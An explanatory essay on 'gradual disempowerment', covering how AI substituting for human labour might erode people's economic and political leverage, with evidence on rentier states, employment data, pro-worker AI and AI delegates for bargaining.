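# AI and other technologies for keeping people in control of their economies and governments

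## How people could lose influence and what the proposed technologies would do

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in many small steps, without a takeover or a plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea. People would lose agency, the capacity to set goals, alone or together, and to influence events in line with those goals. The technologies proposed to protect that capacity include AI that makes workers more productive instead of redundant, AI agents that each act for only one person, software that helps groups bargain, AI for regulators, and brain implants. Whether any of these would help depends on why large institutions serve ordinary people.

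### Why institutions have needed people

Economies serve people partly because firms need them as workers and customers. Most customers can buy things only because another firm pays them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. In their example, farmers, shippers and baristas get a cup of coffee to a customer mostly out of self-interest. They attend to her wishes because she has money, and she has money mainly because someone wants her work.

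Governments need taxes, soldiers and officials, and they need most people to obey most laws without police supervision. A state that wants skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and widen political rights. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, think this incentive did much to make modern states responsive. Dictators also depend on people, at least on the members of their security services, who can refuse orders.

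Culture is tied to people's wellbeing in a similar but looser way. Beliefs and customs have only ever spread through people, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states and ideologies have driven people to genocide, but they argue that a system that runs on people can neglect them only so far before it fails.

AI could loosen each of these ties. A firm that can rent AI labour has less to fear from a strike. A state that taxes AI profits loses less when its citizens are poor or badly schooled, and one that automates surveillance and weapons has fewer soldiers who might refuse to fire. AI systems already write songs and stories, and a growing number of people describe chatbots as close friends. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, people could move on to harder ones. The worry is that AI could take over the harder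 tasks as well. If AI progress stalls well short of that, the argument is much weaker.

### The comparison with oil states

Some states already fund themselves without taxing their people much. Political scientists call them rentier states. Their governments rely on payments from abroad, usually for oil, which they receive directly and which only a few people help to generate. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit compares a future state run mostly by AI to these oil states, which he says tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes.

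The evidence partly supports him. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. He cites a meta-analysis by Ahmadov that pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. The usual explanation is that people who pay taxes want to know where the money goes. Paler ran one of the few field experiments on this, in the Indonesian district of Blora. She found that a "taxation" treatment led to closer monitoring of public officials and a "windfall" treatment did not.

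Scholars still dispute much of this, including the mechanism. When Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 and controlled for country and year, the correlation lost significance or even changed sign. Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments seized the industry from foreign firms and started collecting the money themselves.

On Ross's reading, oil's best-supported effect is to keep existing autocracies in power. Findings on democracies conflict, and some studies find that oil makes them more stable. Norway, for example, had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil, and it has remained one. So the comparison with oil gives fair reason to fear that AI revenue would entrench dictators, but much weaker reason to expect it to undo an established democracy. The comparison may also understate the danger, because an oil state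 still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and AI might replace them too.

### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues build their case from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures at present broadly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees that they will. The paper calls this "alignment", a word that AI researchers more often use for whether an AI system does what its designers or users intend.
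2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human labour and thought.
3. As the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Money buys policy, for instance, and policy makes money.
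6. If several systems drift far enough together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme they cannot secure their own survival.

Competition makes it hard for companies to avoid replacing workers. CBS News gives the example of a company that makes hammers. The owner likes the staff and would rather keep them, but a rival buys robots that work all night. Customers want the cheapest hammer, so the owner must also buy robots or close.

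The same example shows why Kulveit and colleagues think it is not enough to align each AI system with its user. Even if every robot in the factory does exactly what the owner asks, the owner does what the market rewards, and the workers still lose the wages that gave firms and governments a reason to attend to them. Good alignment would protect people from machines with hostile goals, but the drift the paper describes can happen without such machines.

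The paper argues that taxing robots and sending everyone a cheque would still leave people dependent on a state they no longer finance. The state would gain economic power over them when it needs them least. The paper seems right that this would weaken people's influence, but it may overstate how much. Pensioners in many democracies live partly on public money and politicians still court them, though other people's work sustains those countries.

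In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, but their share in economic and political decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, which is more severe, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a paper on disempowerment in everyday chatbot use, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams win on efficiency but their output drifts from what people value, people start to lose influence even while humans still do some of the work.

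People can hand tasks to machines without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate all the time and keep the means to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. Nobody knows how far machines would have to replace people to reach that point. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds among their open research questions, and they argue from mechanisms and historical parallels without giving their own probability of the outcome.

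### The remedies

Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They sort the partial remedies into four kinds: measuring how much influence people still have; using rules, taxes and social norms to prevent AI from gaining too much; strengthening human influence; and "system-wide alignment", research into how a society of people and AI systems could keep serving human ends.

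They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps. Every limit reduces profit, which creates a motive to evade it, and a country that limits AI may fall behind one that does not. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI by the token (the unit of text AI companies use to meter their models' work), urges governments to act before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. If its argument is right, so is its advice to act early. But taxes have a further problem, because a government that depends on a token tax becomes more like an oil state. The tax therefore protects people only while something else keeps the government answerable to them.

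Most of the technology belongs under strengthening human influence, where the paper lists:

- Democratic processes that are faster, more representative and more robust.
- AI systems, or at least AI outputs, that people can understand, so that they can still find their own way through law, science and official procedure.
- AI delegates. A delegate is an AI agent that searches, negotiates or speaks for one person or group and should serve only them; that person or group is its principal. The hope is that delegates could keep up with the competition that is displacing people.
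- Institutions that are robust to human obsolescence, which is to say that they go on serving people whose work nobody needs. The paper does not describe one.
- Tools for forecasting, cooperation and bargaining. These include conditional prediction markets, in which traders bet on what would follow if, say, a certain policy went ahead.
- Research on the relationship between people and larger systems of many interacting agents.

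Each entry runs to a line or two, so the list is more a research agenda than a set of designs. It has no entry for implants, drugs or other ways of raising people's abilities, and none for equipping regulators with AI, though both ideas have advocates. Kulveit and colleagues warn that making a system easier for people to steer may not be enough. A direct democracy, for example, might serve its citizens worse in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to whatever had gone wrong in the culture.

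### Ability, voice and leverage

The influence these tools are supposed to strengthen includes at least three things. Ability is what a person can do, such as find a fact, draft a contract or run a business. Voice is being heard by whoever makes the decision. Leverage is the power to make others change course because one can withhold something they need, such as labour, taxes, votes or consent.

A tenant whose landlord wants 15% more rent could have an AI delegate read her lease, compare rents in the neighbourhood and draft a good reply within a minute. This adds to her ability. If the landlord also runs an online portal and reads every message, she has a voice too. But if thirty other applicants would take the flat tomorrow at the higher rent, she has no more leverage than before, and the landlord can still refuse.

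The delegate does better when it uncovers leverage that the tenant already had. It might find that the flat next door has stood empty for months and the landlord cannot afford a second vacancy, or that the law caps the increase. If there is a legal cap, the letter works because a court can enforce it, but the court's power comes from the state, which again raises the question of why the state should care about tenants. Software that helped all forty households in the building refuse the increase together would give them new leverage, since no landlord can replace forty tenants quickly. That leverage lasts only as long as the landlord wants tenants. If a data-centre company offers more for the site than any rent could match, nothing the households withhold will change the outcome.

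The paper's explicit and implicit channels do not exactly match voice and leverage. A strike is an explicit act, but it works because others need the strikers' labor. A vote gives people leverage if politicians who lose an election have to leave office, but only voice if the government can ignore the result.

### AI agents in late 2026 and the proposals on offer

By November 2026 AI agents are capable but very uneven. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* shows the model filling in a tax form and hunting for an apartment, so an agent that acts for a tenant is plausible, though these are the company's own demonstrations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models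 to users. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation non-profit METR, adds that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models' judgment is weaker than their other abilities. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents doing far worse at real work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Even at Anthropic, where METR estimates that models are improving about twice as fast as before, researchers use AI mainly as an assistant rather than a replacement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Capable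 AI is now cheap, but the wholesale replacement of people that the disempowerment argument presumes has not happened, even at the companies that build the systems.

People who take the danger seriously disagree about what to build. Some want to steer AI towards making workers' contributions more valuable, so that firms keep needing them. Others would give every person a delegate, or build tools for groups, arguing that people often fail to use the power they have because organising is too hard. Another camp would raise human capabilities directly, through brain interfaces, drugs or genetics. Critics of all these approaches argue that a tool can make people more capable and perhaps give them more say, but can't make an institution need people it has stopped needing.

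## AI that complements workers and AI that replaces them

If firms look after workers because they need them, one way to protect workers is to build AI that keeps them needed. Complementary AI raises the value of a person's contribution to a task, while substitutive AI does the task in the person's place. Several prominent economists think that companies invest too much in substitutive AI and that governments could steer more investment toward complementary AI.

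### The Turing Trap

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could imitate a human. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that researchers and entrepreneurs have treated human likeness as the goal ever since, and that this is dangerous. Machines that imitate workers well enough can replace them, and those workers then lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. The paper calls this a trap because people who have lost their economic power may also lack the political power to change course. When AI extends people's abilities instead, they "retain the power to insist on a share of the value created".

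Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, expects AI that extends human abilities to eventually create far more value than AI that replaces workers. He argues that software that did every existing job for free would save the whole wage bill, but would not by itself create new products or services. He also thinks technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate.

Even if automation turned out to be more profitable than AI that complements workers, it would still reduce workers' leverage, and firms would be much harder to dissuade from automating.

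### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Economists often analyse automation with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed. It treats production as a set of tasks, and each task goes to people or to machines, whichever do it more cheaply. What an industry pays its workers is then its value added (sales minus the materials and services it buys in) multiplied by labour's share of that value:

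wage bill = value added × labour share

When machines take over tasks, labour's share of income falls, which is called the displacement effect. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction. Cheaper production lowers prices, so customers buy more and firms want more labour for the tasks that people still do. Technology can also create new tasks, which raise the labour share as long as people do them better than machines. Workers fare badly when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces, because that person is fully displaced but prices hardly fall.

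At a law firm that reviews contracts, each review might need four hours of judgement, in which a lawyer decides which clauses are dangerous, and four hours of writing. Once AI does the writing at almost no cost, the labour per review halves. If wages stay the same and competition forces the firm to pass on the saving, the price halves too.

Whether total hours rise or fall depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^e, so total hours become 0.5 × 2^e times their old level, which leaves them unchanged at e = 1. At e = 0.5 they fall to 0.71 of that level, and lawyers lose almost a third of their work. At e = 1.5 they rise to 1.41 times that level, and the firm needs more lawyers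 than before.

More generally, if people still do a fraction s of the original work on each review, total hours are s × (1/s)^e, or s^(1−e). The table gives total hours as a multiple of their level before AI.

| Share of the work people still do | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |
| One tenth | 0.32 | 1 | 3.16 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hours in the right-hand column rise until AI does the judgement as well, at which point hours fall to zero at any elasticity. Real demand would not follow this pattern exactly, because nobody wants an unlimited number of contract reviews and AI is never quite free. Still, a profession can grow while AI takes over most of its work, so healthy employment figures are poor evidence that firms will keep needing people.

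New tasks could restore the hours lost by the lawyers in the left-hand column. If e = 0.5 and the writing is automated, hours return to their old level when clients buy about 1.7 hours of new work with each review. For example, the lawyer might renegotiate the dangerous clauses for clients who could not afford this before. Such effects have been large in the past. Autor and colleagues estimated that more than six in ten US workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

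The arithmetic counts every hour of work equally, which is a serious simplification. If AI took over the judgement and left the writing to people, total hours would be the same, but pay would probably fall, because many more people can write up a finding than can spot a dangerous clause.

### What would make AI pro-worker

The distinction between complementing workers and replacing them is central to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), which defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise earns good money only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult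 can learn the guard's job within three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

By that definition, many useful inventions are not clearly pro-worker. An electric cable stripper, or a better model of one, makes an electrician faster, but her earnings may fall if prices fall far enough. A robot that installs the cable makes her expertise obsolete. Some tools let less expert workers do what only experts could do before, which helps newcomers but exposes the experts to competition. Acemoglu and colleagues regard only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker. Their examples are Ethernet and fibre optics, which required electricians to learn to plan and install new kinds of systems.

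They illustrate the choice with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who need vocational training and federal certification in the United States and earn a median of $79,000:

- The Aviation Maintenance Automator watches through a camera on the worker's hard hat and tells an uncertified technician what to do. Airlines no longer need to pay for training or experience, so mechanics' wages fall even if airlines hire more of them.
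- The AMT Assistant suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. Mechanics can handle rarer faults, though veterans may face competition from novices who learn faster.
- AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field so new that there are hardly any incumbents to undercut.

All three tools do roughly the same thing for the customer, which is to lift a vehicle safely. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the direction of technology is partly a choice.

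They also expect that AI will usually work better as a collaborator with experts than as a replacement for them, because it makes mistakes. A robotic surgeon has to be nearly flawless, whereas a stethoscope is useful even if it improves the doctor's diagnosis only a little. The contrast is sound, but it may not protect workers' bargaining power for long, because error rates can fall quickly. As long as OpenAI's agents need help with about half of the research tasks that take a few hours, people have to provide it. If the agents needed help with only 1% of those tasks, the company might need far fewer people.

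### How people use AI at work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of the most detailed data on whether people use AI to complement or automate work. Its Economic Index sorts conversations by how the user works with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document"). It counts as augmentation, Anthropic's word for complementary use, if the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check their work or uses it to learn.

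Augmentation and automation are nearly equally common on Claude's consumer website. Augmentation made up 53% of conversations in February 2026 and 52% the previous November, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of these uses, compared with about 50% on the website. Anthropic (2026) reported in its March edition that the business figure had dropped sharply by February 2026. PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may not mean that businesses had started keeping people more involved.

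The shift from chatbots to agents seems to encourage delegation. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) rated the model's autonomy on a scale from 1 to 5 and found it 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, than in ordinary conversations. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one took a single human prompt.

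These figures describe conversations, but AI that complements one worker can replace another. When a senior engineer spends an hour working through a bug with Claude, the conversation counts as augmentation. If she would otherwise have given the bug to a junior colleague, the firm now needs the junior less. Users seem to sense this. Anthropic linked its usage data to a survey of about 9,700 users, and 57% felt that AI had made their own skills more valuable. Yet over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year. The sample leans heavily towards programmers and managers, and only 12% were women, so the results are weak evidence about workers in general.

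### What has happened to jobs

Payroll data are consistent with firms keeping their experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to language models and splits them into five groups.

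The study found no sign of mass displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

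Firms did this mainly by hiring less. After 2022, young workers in both exposed and other occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but the hiring rate for young workers in exposed occupations fell further behind the rate in other occupations. Slower hiring matters for workers' leverage because graduates who aren't hired have no labour to withhold. Existing workers can strike over layoffs, but they have no obvious occasion to strike when a firm simply doesn't advertise a job.

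The result most relevant to the steering argument comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who combined the payroll records with Anthropic's classification of how people use AI in conversations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation. Complementary use was associated with slightly higher growth for older workers, about 2.4 points for those aged 41 to 49. One explanation they consider is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a graduate brings, and complements knowledge gained through years of practice. Later usage data show a mixed pattern for complementary use among young workers, so the evidence that automation does harm is stronger than the evidence that complementary use helps.

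Critics have offered other explanations for the young workers' losses. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at firms with records going back to 2018. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind.

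| Adjustment | Relative decline, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three together | 8.0 |

Education explains much of the result, and interest rates almost none of it. After all three adjustments, the margin of error includes zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or adjusting for education may remove part of the effect it is supposed to isolate, since AI may hurt graduates because it is good at what degrees teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, which is some evidence against the first explanation.

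There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, though the gap had returned to roughly its earlier size by late 2022. The divergence is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not causal.

Other studies in the United States and Britain have found similar effects on young workers, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations but tentative signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, TechInformed reports. In July, McCrory argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune (2026) contrasted with the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario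 Amodei. Amodei had said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The data so far don't support the unemployment figure, but his forecast runs until 2030.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews about 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, so the sample is not neutral.

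Anthropic may be the closest thing to the law firm after AI takes over the writing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. Human attention became the bottleneck, because even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring.

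For now, AI seems to complement workers who already have judgement and to replace some of the work that used to teach it to beginners. Experienced workers keep their leverage and may gain some. The evidence that AI caused the fall in hiring is suggestive, but weaker than the headline figure of 19% makes it look.

### Why firms may favour replacement

Even if complementary AI creates more value, firms do not necessarily build it. Acemoglu and colleagues blame this on the incentives of firms and developers, the tendency of research to continue along its existing path, and an ideology that prizes automation.

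OpenAI's central goal reflects the ideology of replacing workers. The company aims to build artificial general intelligence, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Benchmarks reinforce this ideology. One that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite scores AI by how often its work matches or beats that of an industry professional. Engineers who improve that score get better at producing a professional's output without the professional. Measuring how much better nurses or electricians work with AI would require a different test, in which they use it themselves.

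When a worker and software cost about the same, taxes can determine which one a firm chooses. US employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, so a worker with wages of $100 costs the firm $107.65. If software can do the same work for $105, the firm saves money by switching, even though the software costs $5 more than the worker's wages.

Control over staff gives firms another reason to automate. A manager who can credibly threaten to replace people can pay them less, even if she never carries out the threat. The firm gains, but society as a whole does not, because the money only moves from workers to owners. A firm may therefore pay for automation that adds little or nothing to total output. Hollywood's screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but they went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which might turn their expertise into a cheap commodity. They were wise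 to strike then, because the studios still needed them.

Training creates a similar problem. Every law firm wants experienced lawyers, but a firm that trains beginners may lose them to a rival just as they become useful. The work beginners did used to cover part of the cost of training them. If AI does that work, each firm has more reason to leave the training to others, and eventually they may all run short of lawyers with judgement.

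These are reasons to expect a bias towards replacement, but they don't show how large it is. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that some automation is a better way to do the work. For example, diabetics once needed considerable expertise to measure their own blood glucose, and few people would want to return to that.

### What governments could do

Of the nine policy directions that Acemoglu and colleagues propose, tax reform requires the least foresight. If a government taxed labour and capital more evenly, firms would lose a tax incentive to automate, and officials would not have to decide which software is good for workers. A special tax on robots or AI is cruder. The token tax that *Position* favours, for example, would apply to AI that assists a mechanic as well as to AI that replaces her.

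Public spending could do more, because governments pay for much of health care and education, two fields where Acemoglu and colleagues want targeted investment. A public hospital system could ask suppliers for software that lets nurses handle harder cases, and turn down software whose only benefit is a smaller payroll. It would need people who understand both AI and nursing to tell the two apart, which is one argument for more AI expertise inside government, another of the nine proposals. Governments could also use pro-worker AI with their own staff. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of decision support for patent examiners.

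Grants and competitions could pay for tools that the market neglects, and stronger antitrust enforcement might help developers with different ideas compete. Acemoglu and colleagues would also loosen occupational licensing, which could let a nurse with good software do some of a doctor's work. They acknowledge that such changes help some people and hurt others.

Two of their proposals bear directly on workers' leverage: giving workers a voice in how employers design and introduce AI, and protecting workers' expertise as intellectual property. The imaginary AMT Assistant learned from a vast set of cases that experienced mechanics had handled. If mechanics had rights over those records, they would have something to withhold besides their labour, and could ask for a share of the proceeds or a say in how airlines use the tool. Such a right would be most valuable before the developer has the data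 and, like a legal cap on rent, would work only while courts enforce it.

### Whether anyone can tell the difference in advance

The economist Joshua Gans also wants more equal incomes, but the case for pro-worker AI annoyed him. After reading Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, he was not sure anyone knows what pro-worker AI is.

He has a point, because people who favour steering classify similar designs differently. An article from INET, an economics research institute, praises augmented-reality devices that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks step by step. It contrasts them with self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs. But these devices closely resemble the Aviation Maintenance Automator, which Acemoglu and colleagues use as their example of a tool that destroys the value of expertise. Both descriptions can be right, because the same device can complement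 newcomers by letting them do jobs they could not have done before, while certified mechanics lose the premium for their training.

New tasks are even harder to foresee. No official in 1940 could have planned for data scientists, but the United States had 246,000 of them in 2024. New jobs are not always good jobs, either. Amazon created more than 1.5 million between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, but they paid little because they required little scarce expertise, and they are now at risk of automation. And if AI learns new tasks as quickly as people do, new tasks will stop restoring the demand for labour.

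This objection is strong against a government that wants to approve or forbid particular designs, but much weaker against the other measures. Even tax treatment requires no predictions about technology, and a public buyer can try a tool in a few hospitals, see what happens to nurses' work and pay, and reverse its decision. Research funders back projects without knowing which will succeed, and steering could work the same way if the choices are somewhat better than chance.

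Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, modelled which innovations are best for workers. The answer depends on how well the technology complements labour, how poor the affected workers are, and how large a part labour plays in making the goods concerned. Steering innovation to benefit workers does more good where the social safety net works badly. As technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering grow at first but shrink past a critical point, and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Any remaining steering should then aim more at people's wellbeing than at their productivity.

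This makes sense as advice on maximising welfare. There is little point in designing jobs around people if a machine does the work far better and the proceeds could support everyone. But a government would have to redistribute those proceeds just when, by Kulveit and colleagues' argument, it had least reason to. Preserving people's leverage is therefore a reason to keep steering for longer than the welfare calculation alone would justify, and to put redistribution into law while employers and governments still need people's work.

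## The case for giving every person an AI delegate

Complementary AI would protect people's influence by keeping their work valuable. People also have influence through their savings, legal rights and votes, but many use these badly because they lack time or expertise. Supporters of AI delegates believe ordinary people could defend their interests if each had a capable agent working only for them.

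Ryan Greenblatt argues in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025) that giving every human a competitive and aligned AI representative "would resolve most of these concerns", as long as people got one before they lost their power. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, describes such an agent in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* as "a fiduciary extension of yourself". A fiduciary must put another person's interests before their own. In *Scaling Trust* (2026), a programme thesis, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) imagines AI agents as "our faithful representatives".

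### How a delegate would work

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) notes that AI agents already shop and negotiate, though imperfectly. A full delegate would have to do more. Suppose the tenant whose landlord wants 15% more rent decides to look for another flat.

1. The agent asks what she wants. She may give it a budget and a maximum commute but forget to mention that she hates ground floors, or the agent may misunderstand her. Shahidi and colleagues expect this to be hardest where people care about many things at once. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may have dozens of criteria.
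2. It builds a model of her and keeps correcting it. If she keeps saving flats with large windows near parks, it can ask whether light and greenery matter to her.
3. It searches. She might have time to view ten flats, but the agent can read thousands of listings and start months before she has to move.
4. It negotiates with the landlords' agents. Suppose she would pay up to £1,200 a month for one flat and the landlord would accept £1,050. Both gain from any rent in between, so an agent that lets slip her limit could cost her up to £150 a month. Software doesn't get tired or bored, so it can haggle with fifty landlords at once.
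5. The two agents agree on what to disclose. ARIA hopes that cryptography will let people prove a fact, such as a sufficient income, without handing over the documents behind it. The landlord could also prove that he had deleted her data afterwards.
6. It asks for her approval. It might book viewings by itself but wait for her before signing a lease. Shahidi and colleagues treat knowing when to defer as a central design problem. An agent that asks about everything saves her no work, and one that never asks may commit her to a flat she dislikes.
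7. It records the deal, explains to her what it agreed and checks that the landlord complies. An escrow account could hold the deposit and release it automatically, but if the landlord won't hand over the keys, she still needs a court.

Once agents make negotiation easy, most of the remaining effort may go into telling the agent what one wants and checking what it did. The economics blog Knowledge Problem points out that people often discover their preferences only by seeing results. The tenant's agent may do exactly what she asked, and she may still learn after a month that she can't stand a forty-minute commute.

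### Coase's argument

When one person's activity harms another, governments usually respond with a general rule, such as a ban on loud parties after 11pm. The economist Ronald Coase argued that the two parties could settle the matter themselves if bargaining were easy. Transaction costs prevent this. These are the costs of finding someone to bargain with, reaching a deal and enforcing it.

Say a host would pay up to £80 to keep a party going, and his neighbour would put up with it for £50. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the host can pay her £65, which leaves each of them £15 better off. If the host has a right to make noise, the neighbour would have to pay him to stop, and she won't offer enough. The party continues either way, but the neighbour is £65 worse off when the host has the right.

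Now suppose that arranging the payment takes £40 worth of time and trouble. The party is worth £80 to the host and quiet is worth £50 to the neighbour, so a deal would create only £30 of value and nobody bothers to make one. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the party ends, even though the host valued it more. People make a deal only if they gain more from it than they spend on arranging it, so AI agents that negotiate for pennies would make many more deals worthwhile.

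In *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that a city could even keep its 11pm curfew as the time when the right to decide about noise passes from the host to the neighbours. Before 11pm the neighbours would pay the host for quiet, and afterwards the host would pay them to allow noise.

### The delivery truck and the 10,000 residents

Krier's main example is a delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a high price for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent compares the street's total fee with the cost of a detour. If forty households charge an average of 10p each, the fee is £4, so the truck takes the detour if it costs £3 but pays the fee if the detour costs £9. When a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. ARIA uses the same example and notes that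 today nobody would draft a contract over £0.02 of pollution, so councils either close the street or let everyone drive through.

Krier also wants agents to help people who are too scattered to organise. If a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and ask for $200 each, or $2 million in total. He calls this a digital union, but its strength depends on the law. The residents can demand payment if the factory needs their consent, but if it already has a right to emit, they have to raise the money themselves and pay the factory to stop.

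Krier proposes two modes of negotiation so that money doesn't decide everything. Willingness to pay would settle commercial questions, such as delivery routes, while each person would have an equal vote on community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood.

The two modes can give opposite answers. Suppose a bar wants to stay open late on a street of 100 households. Seventy would each pay £2 to prevent it and thirty would each pay £10 to allow it. By willingness to pay the bar wins, £300 to £140. By equal votes it loses, 70 to 30. Whoever chooses the mode may therefore choose the result, and Krier gives no clear rule for choosing. He names neighbourhood character as a matter for votes, yet when he imagines a developer who wants to put up an ugly building in a residential area, he has the developer pay the homeowners for their agreement. (How a group should deal with a homeowner who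 holds out for an absurd price is a separate problem.)

### What Krier concedes

The scheme needs a state to enforce agreements. If the truck's company agrees to the clean air fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to make it. The state also has to stop people who are not bargaining at all, such as a terrorist with a pathogen. Someone has to decide who starts with which rights, which Krier considers a constitutional choice. He would begin with existing law and change it through democratic politics, though he admits that this process is now slow and often captured by special interests.

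His most serious caveat, which he takes from Acemoglu, is that people with political power can't credibly promise not to use it later. The residents can sue the factory if it breaks its contract with them. But if the government promises to protect their right to clean air and abolishes that right the next year, no higher authority can hold the government to its promise.

Krier replies that public records of agents' deals would make it politically damaging to take what people own, and that automated audits could catch corruption. These measures help where voters or courts can punish a government that breaks its promises, but not where the government no longer has much reason to fear its citizens.

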